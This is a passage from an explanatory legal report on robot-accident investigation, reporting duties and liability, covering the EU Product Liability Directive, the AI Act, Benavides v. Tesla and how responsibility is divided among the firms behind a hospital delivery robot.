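| Hospital or care home in England | HSE, the care regulator (CQC) or the national body for health-service safety | Little experience with robots |
| Private home | A product-safety authority | It looks for dangerous products and rarely reconstructs a single accident |
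| Shop or amusement park | Police, a workplace inspectorate or a product-safety authority, depending on the harm | Possibly none of them takes the case |

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues doubted that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or the Care Quality Commission (CQC) had the expertise to investigate robot accidents, and proposed that such regulators set up specialised branches. Where no authority is responsible, the injured person can only ask the manufacturer, so Winfield and colleagues want robots to be clearly labelled with their make, model and the manufacturer's contact details.

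Even accidents within an authority's remit can be hard to find. Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's public list, which goes back to 1984, and found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. The two agencies may define robot accidents differently, but anyone relying on OSHA's list would miss at least half of the deaths.

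### Mandatory reporting

Automated vehicles have the strictest reporting rules. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. At the time of the Cruise crash, they had to file a first report within one day and update it on the tenth day. Under an amended order in force since June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. A short deadline helps preserve evidence, but the reports Cruise filed on time left out the most important fact.

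No equivalent order covers humanoids or indoor delivery robots. US employers must report a work-related death within eight hours and an employee's admission to hospital within 24, but this doesn't cover the hospital's visitor, who isn't an employee. In the EU, manufacturers of consumer products must report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, which should cover a humanoid sold for the home. Article 73 of the AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but under the 2026 amendment it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery.

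Winfield and colleagues want all accidents involving robots that work among people to be recorded, including near misses. Authorities would also need to know how much the robots operate to calculate accident rates. NHTSA's *Consent Order* is a useful model. It required Cruise to report its mileage, significant software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days. A hospital robot's manufacturer could report operating hours, model versions, protective stops and contacts in the same way. Reporting would be a significant cost for a small firm, so the duty could apply first to robots heavy or strong enough to injure someone.

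### Blame-free investigation and the courts

Investigators learn more if people can admit mistakes. A supervisor who was looking at another robot may say so if her statement will be used only to improve staffing, but not if her employer can dismiss her for it or a lawyer can read it out in court. Winfield and colleagues therefore want to keep accident investigation separate from discipline and liability, as aviation does.

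Aviation only partly separates safety investigations from liability. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident report in a damages suit, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. EU law protects witness statements taken in air accident investigations, but national authorities can order their disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

A rule that kept all the evidence out of court would be unfair to the visitor, who may have no other way to show why the robot hit her. It would also protect companies that mislead investigators. The rule should probably depend on the type of evidence. The log, the video and the model version existed before anyone promised confidentiality, so both the investigators and the visitor's lawyer should have them. Interviews and the investigators' own analysis can stay protected, except where someone has deliberately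 lied.

Winfield and colleagues propose an investigation team of three independent members, one to lead and two with expertise in human-robot interaction and in robot hardware and software, together with a manager from the site and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers. Investigators need the manager and engineer to explain the building and the data, but both work for organisations that may have to pay damages, so they should answer questions and check facts without having a say in the conclusions.

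The threat of prosecution can encourage openness as well as silence. When prosecutors settled with Cruise, they gave the company credit for publishing its internal findings, making witnesses available and sharing some legally privileged documents. Cruise offered this cooperation only after learning that the government had opened an investigation.

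## What an injured person can claim, and from whom

Even if investigators find out why the robot hit the visitor, she still needs a legal claim against someone to recover the cost of her treatment and her lost wages. She can argue that the robot was defective, that someone was careless, or that whoever runs a dangerous thing must pay for the harm it does. Each argument requires different proof, and she can often make more than one.

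### Defects, carelessness and dangerous things

| Route | What the visitor must prove | Usual defendant | Why a learned model makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect, her injury, and that the defect caused it | The manufacturer | No faulty line of code to point to, and one bad movement doesn't show that the model is unsafe |
| Negligence | That someone who owed her reasonable care fell short of it and so injured her | The hospital, the supervision firm or the manufacturer | The model can err although everyone took reasonable care |
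| Strict liability for a dangerous thing | That the thing injured her and the defendant was in charge of it | Whoever keeps or runs it | The law may not cover robots, and several firms may share control |

Under product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay if its robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, even if it was careful and tested the robot thoroughly. But human porters bump into visitors too, so a single collision does little to prove that the robot was less safe than that. The visitor has to show that the model fails too often, or that the robot lacked a safeguard that would have caught the failure. The missing safeguard is usually easier to prove, because she doesn't have to explain how the model works.

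For negligence, she has to find a careless person or company. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose the hospital could slow the robot from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s for the last 2 m before each side door. This would add 4.7 seconds per door, or about 95 hours a year at 200 doors a day. If an hour of robot time is worth €5, the delay costs €475 a year. If a collision costs €20,000 on average, the hospital is careless not to slow the robot when doing so would prevent more than one collision every 42 years. Nobody knows the model's true failure rate, but the visitor only has to show that it is above this low threshold.

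The injured person's negligence claim fails if the hospital bought a certified robot, followed the instructions and slowed the robot at doors, and the model then made a kind of error nobody had seen before.

Strict liability of the operator would cover that case, but countries differ on when it applies. In France, whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing is generally liable for the harm it does, so a visitor hurt by a robot in a private clinic could sue the clinic without proving a defect or a careless employee. If a remote supervisor was driving the robot, the clinic might reply that her firm had control, and the log's takeover entries would become the key evidence. Germany makes the keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable, but has traditionally exempted vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h. US courts reserve strict liability mostly for activities such as blasting, which stay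 dangerous even with reasonable care, so a delivery robot moving at walking speed probably wouldn't qualify.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. Neither a contract nor national law may cap the amount. The visitor has three years to sue once she knows of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

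Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre. A company that supplies the vision-language-action model is therefore also a manufacturer, and if the model was defective, the visitor can sue that company as well as the robot's maker. Open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a robot maker that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

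A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The recitals explain a directive's purpose but don't bind like its articles. Their most important passage for learned models states that a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under the recitals, lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children are also foreseeable, and a warning, such as a sticker telling visitors to keep clear, cannot make an otherwise defective robot safe.

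The second large change is that manufacturers can be liable for some defects that arise after sale. They can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but they lose this defence if it comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. If the robot's maker installed model version 4.2 six months after delivery, it is as responsible for that version as for the original. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as controlling the product, so almost every robot with a learned model will stay within its manufacturer's control for years.

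It is less clear how far this covers remote supervision. The Directive treats a digital service as a component, called a "related service", if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The video link and its software probably qualify, since an autonomous mobile machine must not operate without an active supervisory function. The supervisor's judgement looks more like an ordinary service, which the Directive excludes. If she gave a bad instruction, the visitor would probably have to prove negligence.

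Manufacturers still have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available while the product was in their control could not have revealed the defect. A robot maker might argue that nobody could have predicted how the model would respond to that particular image. This argument should usually fail because the defect is the tendency to miss people near doors, which staged tests can reveal even if nobody can predict each case. Member states may also remove the defence for particular categories of product.

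A robot already in service before the deadline stays under the old law, but a later modification or update may bring it under the new rules, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day. The directive's recitals support this only for substantial modifications, such as a new model that lets a linen robot handle medicines and so creates a new hazard.

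### Disclosure and presumptions

The visitor still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a log full of four-digit codes.

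Several presumptions make proof easier. The manufacturer may rebut any of them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds the model's proposals |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The robot keeps driving after its scanner fails |
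| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | The arm lashes out while the robot is parked |
| A proven defect typically causes this kind of injury | The causal link | The brakes were too weak, and the robot hit someone |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely | Nobody can explain why the model ignored the visitor |

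The last presumption was written with learned models in mind. Under the recitals, machine learning counts as a source of complexity, and a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. She must still show that a defect is likely, and may need an expert to read the log and replay the model. For a minor injury such as a bruised shoulder, the expert could cost more than she would receive in compensation.

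### Can logs kept for authorities reach the visitor?

The word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation's recording duties is better read as limiting why the manufacturer has to record the data, while leaving open who may use data that already exist. A manufacturer could argue that the word keeps these logs out of a private lawsuit, but the Directive's disclosure rule covers any relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal and makes no exception for regulatory records. Under the Directive's recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks the means of logging that EU or national law requires, which would make little sense if claimants could never see the logs.

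This argument could fail, because the binding article ties the presumption to safety rules that protect against the damage suffered, and a log doesn't stop a robot from hitting anyone. Until a court rules on it, the visitor's lawyer should ask for the data under the disclosure rule and rely on the missing-log presumption only as a fallback.

Who holds the log may cause more trouble than its purpose. If the hospital stores the log and the visitor sues the manufacturer, the log may not be at the defendant's disposal, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Germany has closed this gap. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order suppliers, software and service providers, and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence when they are not parties to the case. The same rule should cover the hospital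 and the supervision firm. However, third parties may refuse disclosure to protect trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if they refuse. Authorities can hand over only those logs they have already requested from the manufacturer.

At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, German experts disagreed about how far disclosure should go, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The consumer federation's Felix Methmann wanted a right to information before any lawsuit. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for one, because the prospect of a court order would already encourage firms to disclose. He also doubted that Germany was free to extend the duty to third parties. The Directive's recitals list third parties among the matters it doesn't regulate, so the extension will probably survive. Wagner's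 first point is less convincing for robots, whose logs may be deleted before a lawsuit begins. The Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only one year, but the visitor has three years to sue.

### Uneven national laws

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished and 12 countries as under way. The other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The report did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its Act on 27 October. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

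A directive binds governments, and a claimant generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If a country is late in passing the new Directive into national law, the visitor would have to persuade the court to read the old law in line with the Directive, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

The finished laws will differ too, although the Directive aims at uniform rules. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a claimant there need only face difficulties in proving her case. The German Act also includes products marketed on 9 December itself. The Directive omits that day, because it covers products marketed after 9 December and preserves the old law for those marketed before it.

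### The AI Liability Directive and its Italian successor

The Product Liability Directive seldom makes the hospital liable, because the hospital neither made nor sold the robot. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with claims based on carelessness. Courts could have ordered a provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, amid a wider debate about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

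Supporters of the proposal argued that without it, a victim's chances of succeeding in a claim against a careless AI user would depend on the country where the accident happened. Opponents replied that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered most of the same issues, and that a third set of rules would add cost and uncertainty before anyone had seen how the first two worked. The opponents' argument is strong for manufacturers but weak for deployers such as the hospital. Even so, the visitor would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, so the proposal would not have helped in the hardest case, where everyone had been careful.

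Italy has since adopted similar tools on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets a court order either the opponent or a third party to disclose an AI system's logs and information about human oversight. If the opponent refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted, but a third party risks a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000. A manufacturer with much more at stake might therefore prefer that its supplier pay the penalty rather than disclose the evidence.

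The decree also presumes a causal link when the damage results from a breach of the AI Act. This would have been very useful against a hospital that had neglected human oversight. But most of the Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery, so an Italian visitor hit by a robot may have no breach to rely on. She can still use the disclosure rule, because it covers harm from AI systems generally.

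### Design defects and workplace injuries in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two common tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

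The consumer-expectations test suits familiar products such as ladders, but ordinary people have hardly any expectations of a humanoid robot, and those they have may come from staged videos. The risk-utility test suits robots better, provided the claimant proposes a simple addition, such as a lower speed limit at doors, rather than a better neural network. She can then compare the addition's cost with the injuries it would prevent, much as in Hand's formula.

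For an injured worker, by contrast, workers' compensation pays for treatment and part of lost wages without proof of fault, and in return the worker generally can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue the machine's manufacturer, which can therefore be the only defendant even if the employer had removed the machine's safety fence. In 1979, a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to retrieve parts. His family sued the robot's maker, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

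### Benavides v. Tesla

The fullest test of these rules so far came from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a dropped phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside an SUV parked on the shoulder. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, but McGee was overriding its speed control by pressing the accelerator.

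McGee settled with the victims' side separately, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more safeguards: a geofence to keep Autopilot off roads such as this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The jury could judge these arguments without examining the driving software. A claimant could make similar arguments about a hospital robot that can enter a closed ward, has an inattentive supervisor or lacks a scanner facing the side doors.

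The Washington Post reported that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes, but that Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the key data. Their experts then recovered data from the car's computer, and Tesla found a copy on its own server. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. American courts give claimants wide access to an opponent's evidence before trial, but that access helped these plaintiffs only once they could show that the data existed. The European presumption of a defect has the same weakness, because a court can hardly penalise a company for withholding a file that the court and the claimant don't know exists.

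In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the amount Tesla owed to almost $243 million. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

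In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request to throw out the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than" supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, and the case was still pending in August.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that supports Tesla, argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash and that the three features were not industry custom. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer built the product. The Chamber also warns that companies will leave out a safety feature if including it obliges them to add others. That warning deserves some weight, but the claim about 2019 is too broad for two of the features. General Motors had sold a system with a geofence and a driver-facing camera since 2017, the same year the NTSB recommended that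 carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It is less clear whether either feature would have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator, and this is probably Tesla's best point on appeal.

The punitive award is more vulnerable. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court used only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it used the whole loss, the limit would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded, and would not reduce the award.

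### Suits over other robots

No court appears to have decided a case yet in which a humanoid robot run by a learned model injured someone. The best-known humanoid suit so far is an employment case. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company, claiming it had dismissed him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The suit still matters to injured people because internal warnings can be evidence of what a manufacturer knew.

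Conventional factory robots produce more ordinary injury claims. In 2025, a robotics technician sued Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million, alleging that a robotic arm knocked him unconscious while he was helping to dismantle it at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, in 2023. Collisions with pavement delivery robots have drawn press attention but little case law, probably because most injuries are minor and companies can settle them cheaply. As a result, nobody knows how a court would treat a case in which a learned model misjudged a pedestrian.

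### Britain and China

Britain has a simpler route for people hit by self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 Act, the vehicle's insurer pays if the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that a driver was careless. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have a company that answers to the authorities for how it drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The government aims to have the 2024 Act fully working in the second half of 2027.

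Neither Act covers a robot in a hospital corridor, so a British visitor would have to rely on negligence or on a product liability law from 1987. That law covers the robot as a machine, but it is unclear whether it covers software supplied separately. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, so the law is unlikely to change soon. Northern Ireland must adopt the new EU Directive under its special trade rules.

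In China, where most of the humanoid accidents of 2025 and 2026 took place, an injured person can claim against more parties. The Civil Code lets them sue either the producer or the seller of a defective product. It also requires organisers of mass events and operators of places such as shopping centres and entertainment venues to take reasonable steps to keep people safe. The family of the girl kicked in the Xiangyang science museum could therefore argue that the museum had let spectators stand too close, without knowing whether a person or a program had caused the kick. This duty is useful to people injured at the Chinese shows because a missing barrier is far easier to prove than a faulty model. However, Chinese law exempts producers from liability for defects that science could not detect when they put the product into circulation, and it has no equivalent of the new European presumptions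 for complex technology.

### The visitor, the nurse and the resident

Suppose the hospital robot went on the market in Germany in 2027 and hit a person at 0.41 m/s, as in the reconstructed collision.

| Injured person | Against the manufacturer | Other sources of compensation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Product liability | Negligence claims against the hospital or supervision firm | Showing that the robot should have been slower at the door |
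| Nurse | Product liability | Statutory accident insurance | She normally can't sue the hospital |
| Resident at home | Product liability | A contract claim against the seller | Obtaining data from the manufacturer's server |

The visitor's best evidence is the counterfactual run at 0.5 m/s, in which the robot stops before reaching her. It supports her claim against the manufacturer that a safe robot slows down before side doors. It also supports a negligence claim against the hospital, because the hospital's own rules allowed 1.0 m/s. The hospital would point out that the collision happened at 14:07, before visiting hours began at 15:00. That defence is weak because patients and staff use the same door all day. The hospital would also find it hard to argue that she was at fault for walking through a doorway.

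A claim that the supervisor reacted too slowly would fail, because even a very quick stop command would have come too late. But if the robot had then pinned the visitor to the wall and nobody had answered the alert for ten minutes, the supervision firm could be liable for any further injuries the delay caused.

If the robot had hit a nurse at work, accident insurance would pay for her treatment and part of her lost income even if nobody was at fault. In exchange, she could claim from her employer only in exceptional cases, such as deliberate harm. The insurance doesn't pay for pain and suffering, so a product liability claim is still worthwhile for a serious injury. She could bring one under the Directive, just as the visitor could.

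A resident injured by a home robot may also be its owner and operator. The manufacturer could ask the court to reduce her compensation if she had negligently ignored a safety update, but not merely because she hadn't watched the robot constantly. If an employee of the manufacturer was driving the robot remotely, the resident could also rely on that person's carelessness. Her position on evidence could be worse than the visitor's. If authorities classed the robot as a household appliance outside the Machinery Regulation, the Regulation's logging duties would not apply, and she couldn't argue that a missing log made the robot defective. An injured guest could also sue the manufacturer, but could claim against the resident only if the resident had been careless.

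### Who should pay when nobody was careless

Defenders of fault-based liability argue that a company should pay only for harm it could have prevented, and that this rewards care. Under this rule, a small care home that was not at fault would not face ruin over a model it couldn't inspect. But the injured bystander would then bear the loss, despite being even less able to inspect the model and gaining nothing from the robot.

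Strict operator liability moves that loss to whoever benefits. It also affects how often people use robots. Suppose a non-urgent daytime robot trip is worth €0.50 to the hospital but causes €0.80 of harm on average, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a fault rule, the hospital pays nothing for that harm, so it sends the robot. Under strict liability, it has a reason to wait until the corridor is empty. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI.

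The opponents' best reply is that applying strict liability to robots alone may lead a hospital to keep using porters for essential trips even where porters cause more harm. Suppose porters cause €1.00 of harm per trip and robots cause €0.80, but courts blame carelessness for only a tenth of the harm porters cause. The hospital then pays €0.10 in compensation for a porter's trip and €0.80 for a robot's. It still seems right to accept this drawback in places open to the public, at least until someone has shown that robots there are safer than people, because the hospital can spread the loss through its prices and insurance and an injured visitor can't.

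A compensation fund would pay victims without a lawsuit, even if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt or nobody could identify it. New Zealand has covered almost all accidental injuries this way since 1974 and largely bars claims for compensation in court. Levies on firms could rise with their accident records, to address the usual objection that a flat levy removes their reason to be careful. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use or create funds for victims who can't recover compensation from anyone, preferably without public money. Methmann proposed a fund modelled on Germany's fund for insolvent travel companies, and the German parliament has asked the government to examine a privately financed one. Such a fund would be a modest and sensible supplement to liability.

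The most radical proposal is to give robots legal personality, so that the robot itself owes the damages. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider this status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The best argument for it is that a victim would have one obvious defendant, even if four firms had shaped the robot's behaviour and none had been careless. But a robot owns nothing, so its maker, owner or insurer would have to supply the money, and the law can require them to pay the victim directly. A manufacturer might also put very little money into the robot's account and tell the victim to claim from the robot. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter.

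## How responsibility is divided between organisations

A court can divide the cost of the visitor's injury among the firms behind the robot after the collision, but the firms have to agree long before then who does each task. Otherwise, the integrator and the hospital may each assume that the other checks the scanner and leave it unchecked.

### Six firms behind one robot

The hospital case has involved a manufacturer, an integrator, the hospital and a supervision firm. Suppose the manufacturer also buys its vision-language-action model from a separate supplier, and the hospital rents its building from a property company.

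| Firm | What it controls | What it can know | Main duties under EU and national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data and new model versions | Test results from many robots, but little about this corridor | Liability for a defective component; few direct duties under machinery law unless it sells the model separately as a safety component |
| Manufacturer | The robot's design, its safety controller and the model version it installs | Fault reports from all its customers | Meet the safety requirements, keep technical documents for ten years, correct unsafe robots and inform the authorities |
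| Integrator | Sensor positions, routes and speed zones | The building as it was on installation day | The manufacturer's duties if it completes or substantially modifies the machine; otherwise reasonable care and its contract |
| Hospital | Tasks, working hours, staff and local settings | Near misses, and who uses the corridor | Protect its employees and take reasonable care of visitors |
| Supervision firm | The number and training of supervisors | Alerts, video and response times | Reasonable care, its contract, and the safety of its own staff |
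| Site owner | Doors, floors, lighting and perhaps the wifi | Building work and defects | Keep the parts of the building it controls reasonably safe |

A danger can go unnoticed when two organisations each know only part of it. The model supplier may know that its model often misses people in dark clothing, while the hospital knows that its night staff wear navy blue. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents widen these information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's reliability and security. Both works discuss AI agents in general, but the problem is at least as serious for robots, which also depend on the building's doors and floors.

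The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives duties to manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It has no separate category for integrators. A robot arm sold without a specific application counts as "partly completed machinery", and its maker must supply assembly instructions. The integrator that turns it into a working machine and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of that machine. A hospital whose technicians build a robot for the hospital's own use is also a manufacturer. The Regulation gives the supervision firm no duties, although the robot must not operate without a supervisory function.

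### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems. According to the texts published by Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret and override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state.

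The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the deployer, the organisation using the system. These include following the instructions and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

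Since the European Union's 2026 amendment, these articles apply to fewer robots.

| Robot | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| High-risk only as machinery, such as a robot whose safety stop relies on a self-evolving learned detector | No. Delegated acts must reflect Article 14, but Article 26 isn't on the list |
| High-risk as a medical device, such as a surgical robot with AI that needs outside assessment | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
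| Used for a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk, such as evaluating workers' performance | Yes, for that use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Not high-risk | No |

The high-risk rules generally do not apply to robots on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The hospital's delivery robot probably belongs in the last row. AI in a product is high-risk only if an outside body must also assess the product for health and safety reasons. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions, but the delivery robot's model performs none. The delegated acts cover only high-risk AI, so they may never apply to this robot. As with the logging rules, keeping the model out of the stop path reduces the legal duties that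 apply to it.

The loss of Article 26 also affects high-risk machines. Machinery law can require the manufacturer to fit a stop button, but it doesn't require the hospital to give a trained person the authority to suspend the robot. Member states could fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them adopt rules to protect people while a machine is in use, provided the rules don't allow modifications that are incompatible with the Regulation.

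The amended AI Act requires deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but doesn't require any particular level. Oddly, on a literal reading, this duty applies to the hospital if its robot is not high-risk, but not if the robot is high-risk as machinery.

### The hospital's duties as an employer

Workplace law covers part of what Article 26 would have required. Under a 1989 EU directive, employers must assess risks, train their workers and consult them or their representatives when introducing new technologies. Employers remain responsible even if they hire outside safety specialists, and even though workers have duties of their own. If the hospital knows that nobody answers the robot's alerts, it can't leave its nurses' safety to the supervision firm.

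A 2009 directive on work equipment also requires a competent person to inspect equipment after installation if its safety depends on how it was installed. This matters for a robot whose sensors an integrator has positioned for a particular building.

Employers who share a workplace must coordinate their safety measures. It is doubtful whether a supervisor in another city shares the hospital's workplace, so the contract should require this coordination. The directives protect workers but not visitors. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect other people affected by their business, as far as is reasonably practicable.

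### When changing a robot makes someone its manufacturer

Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that machine. That person or firm must reassess the machine and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it conforms. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt.

The definition is narrow, covering only physical or digital changes that are made after the machine's sale or first use and that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a hazard or increase a risk. That hazard or risk must require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

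If the hospital bolts a tall rack to the robot, and the robot then needs a wider base to keep it from tipping over, the hospital becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot. The same happens if the hospital installs another company's AI model that makes the robot drive closer to people, so that it needs an extra scanner connected to the safety controller. This applies even if the hospital leaves out the scanner, because the rule depends on whether the change requires one.

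Staff who switch off a slow-down zone increase the risk, but switching it back on is enough to remove the danger. Switching it off is therefore probably not a substantial modification, although it may well be negligent. A model update planned by the manufacturer is not a substantial modification either, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the robot in any case.

The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they sell the robot under their own name or change it in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer who installs a different AI model before delivery could therefore become the manufacturer more easily than a hospital that installs the same model later.

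The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems it still covers directly, such as an AI-controlled surgical robot. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, shows that a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its name on the system or substantially modifies it. The original provider then loses that status but must normally help the new provider, including by explaining known failures. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment.

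This exception works only if someone can tell planned learning from unplanned change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. For robots, the practical answer is to keep the model fixed between numbered updates.

### Four possible causes of the collision

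Each row below changes one fact in the hospital case.

| Cause | Log entry that would show it | Firm that should answer | Who may share responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model update | Change from version 4.1 to 4.2, with the name of whoever authorised it | Manufacturer | Model supplier, if the fault was already in the model it delivered |
| Badly placed sensor | Scanner position at installation; first detection at 0.80 m | Integrator | Manufacturer, if its instructions prescribed that position |
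| Slow-down zone switched off by staff | Zone disabled at 11:42, with the staff account used | Hospital | Manufacturer, if an ordinary nurse's account could do this |
| Missed remote alert | "Side scanner dirty" received at 13:20 but never opened | Supervision firm | Hospital, if it paid for too few supervisors; manufacturer, if the robot should have stopped by itself |

Investigators have to replay the recorded inputs with both versions, because the version change alone doesn't prove that the update was faulty. If version 4.1 slows down before the door and version 4.2 continues at 1.0 m/s, the manufacturer should be held responsible because it chose to install 4.2. It can then try to recover money from the model supplier.

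A misplaced scanner is harder to identify because the log contains no entry for a person the scanner can't see. Suppose a fixed camera shows the visitor in the open corridor 0.2 s before the scanner first detected her. She and the robot were approaching each other at 2.6 m/s, so a well-placed scanner would have detected her at 1.32 m instead of 0.80 m. The robot needs 1.1 m to stop, so it would have stopped in time. If the integrator fitted the scanner correctly and a cleaner later knocked it sideways, the integrator can use the installation record in its defence, and investigators would turn to the hospital's inspections.

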